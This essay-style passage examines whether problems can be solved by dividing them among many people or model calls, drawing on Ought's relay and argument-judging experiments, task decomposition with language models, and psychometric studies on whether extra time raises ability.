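One optimistic guess is that a ten-level tree of people, each working for a day and consulting ten copies of themselves, could start with no knowledge of calculus and arrive at general relativity. That would take about a billion days of work in total, or three million years. A sceptic replied that a day isn't even long enough to become fluent in calculus. If so, nobody in the tree would understand the theory, and the understanding would have to be spread across many people's questions and answers, as it might be in Searle's Chinese room.

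### Ought's experiments

The research organisation Ought tested how well people can work this way. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that in late 2018, 103 programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns, each receiving the notes and code of the people before them. Each problem would take one programmer working alone about 20 to 90 minutes.

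The programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which might have been enough for one person to solve many of them. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that none of them found in their ten minutes.

One participant sometimes needed all ten minutes to read the notes. He made the most progress when somebody had left him a clear task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans point out that they didn't rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and that practised teams might do better. A relay also passes work along a chain from one person to the next, rather than dividing it among people in a tree. But the results show how quickly catching up can use up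 the extra time that more people provide.

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) asked people to judge arguments instead of producing answers. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

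| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 8% | 0% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 8% | 65% |
| Separate steps with smaller claims and quotations | 42% | 4% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the arguments helped. However, Ought chose the rules for combining the judgments after seeing the results. With two other rules, the version with separate steps was right only 59% and 55% of the time. The results also don't show that separate steps work better than quotations alone.

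Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which matters when an argument passes only if every step does. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, a sound argument of that length passes only 64% of the time.

Other errors arose because the judges couldn't see the whole review. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", and no passage short enough to quote showed that this meant immature adults. Someone who read the whole review could tell from details in several places. Ought expected larger arguments to help, but this experiment doesn't show that they would.

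Dividing a problem works much better when somebody already knows how to divide it. In EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, splitting arithmetic problems into parts let the language model GPT-3 solve ones it couldn't do in one go. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. They had the model choose one move at a time and settled each move by a vote among repeated calls. Without voting, a model that chose each move correctly 99.9% of the time would have practically no chance of finishing. Voting made up for the model's unreliability, but the researchers supplied the strategy.

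### Does extra time make people more able?

In 1937 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to separate a person's speed from their *power*, meaning how hard a problem they can solve. He imagined plotting the chance of success against both the difficulty of a problem and the time allowed. He defined ability as the difficulty at which a person has an even chance of success with unlimited time. A slow person can therefore be more able than a fast one, doing worse when time is short but better when there is enough of it.

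More time can't make up for every lack of ability. If it could, everyone would eventually solve every problem that anyone can, and Thurstone's measure wouldn't distinguish between people, as it does in practice. In 1923 Giles Ruch and Wilhelmine Koerth gave students an intelligence test designed for the US Army. The correlation between scores with the normal time limit and scores with unlimited time was over 0.9, so removing the limit hardly changed the students' ranking.

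Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze (2002) found that people's speed at very simple tasks was more closely related to their scores on timed reasoning tests than to their scores on untimed ones. A reasoning test with a strict time limit therefore partly measures speed.

Brent Bridgeman and colleagues (2004) studied extra time on the SAT, an American university entrance test with scores from 200 to 800. They removed questions from some sections but kept the time limits the same, which gave students up to about 50% more time per question. Verbal scores rose by less than 10 points and mathematics scores by less than 30. Stronger students tended to gain more, and those with scores of 400 or less gained nothing, so extra time didn't make up for a lack of ability.

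One likely reason is that students can't check their answers against a key, so they stop when an answer looks right to them. They also can't use the extra minutes to learn mathematics they were never taught. None of these studies gave people months to work on a problem, or let them read books and ask for help. In 1963 the psychologist John Carroll proposed that aptitude for a subject is the amount of time a student needs to master it under good conditions. On that view, a weak student may eventually be able to solve the problems, but needs months of good teaching rather than a longer exam.
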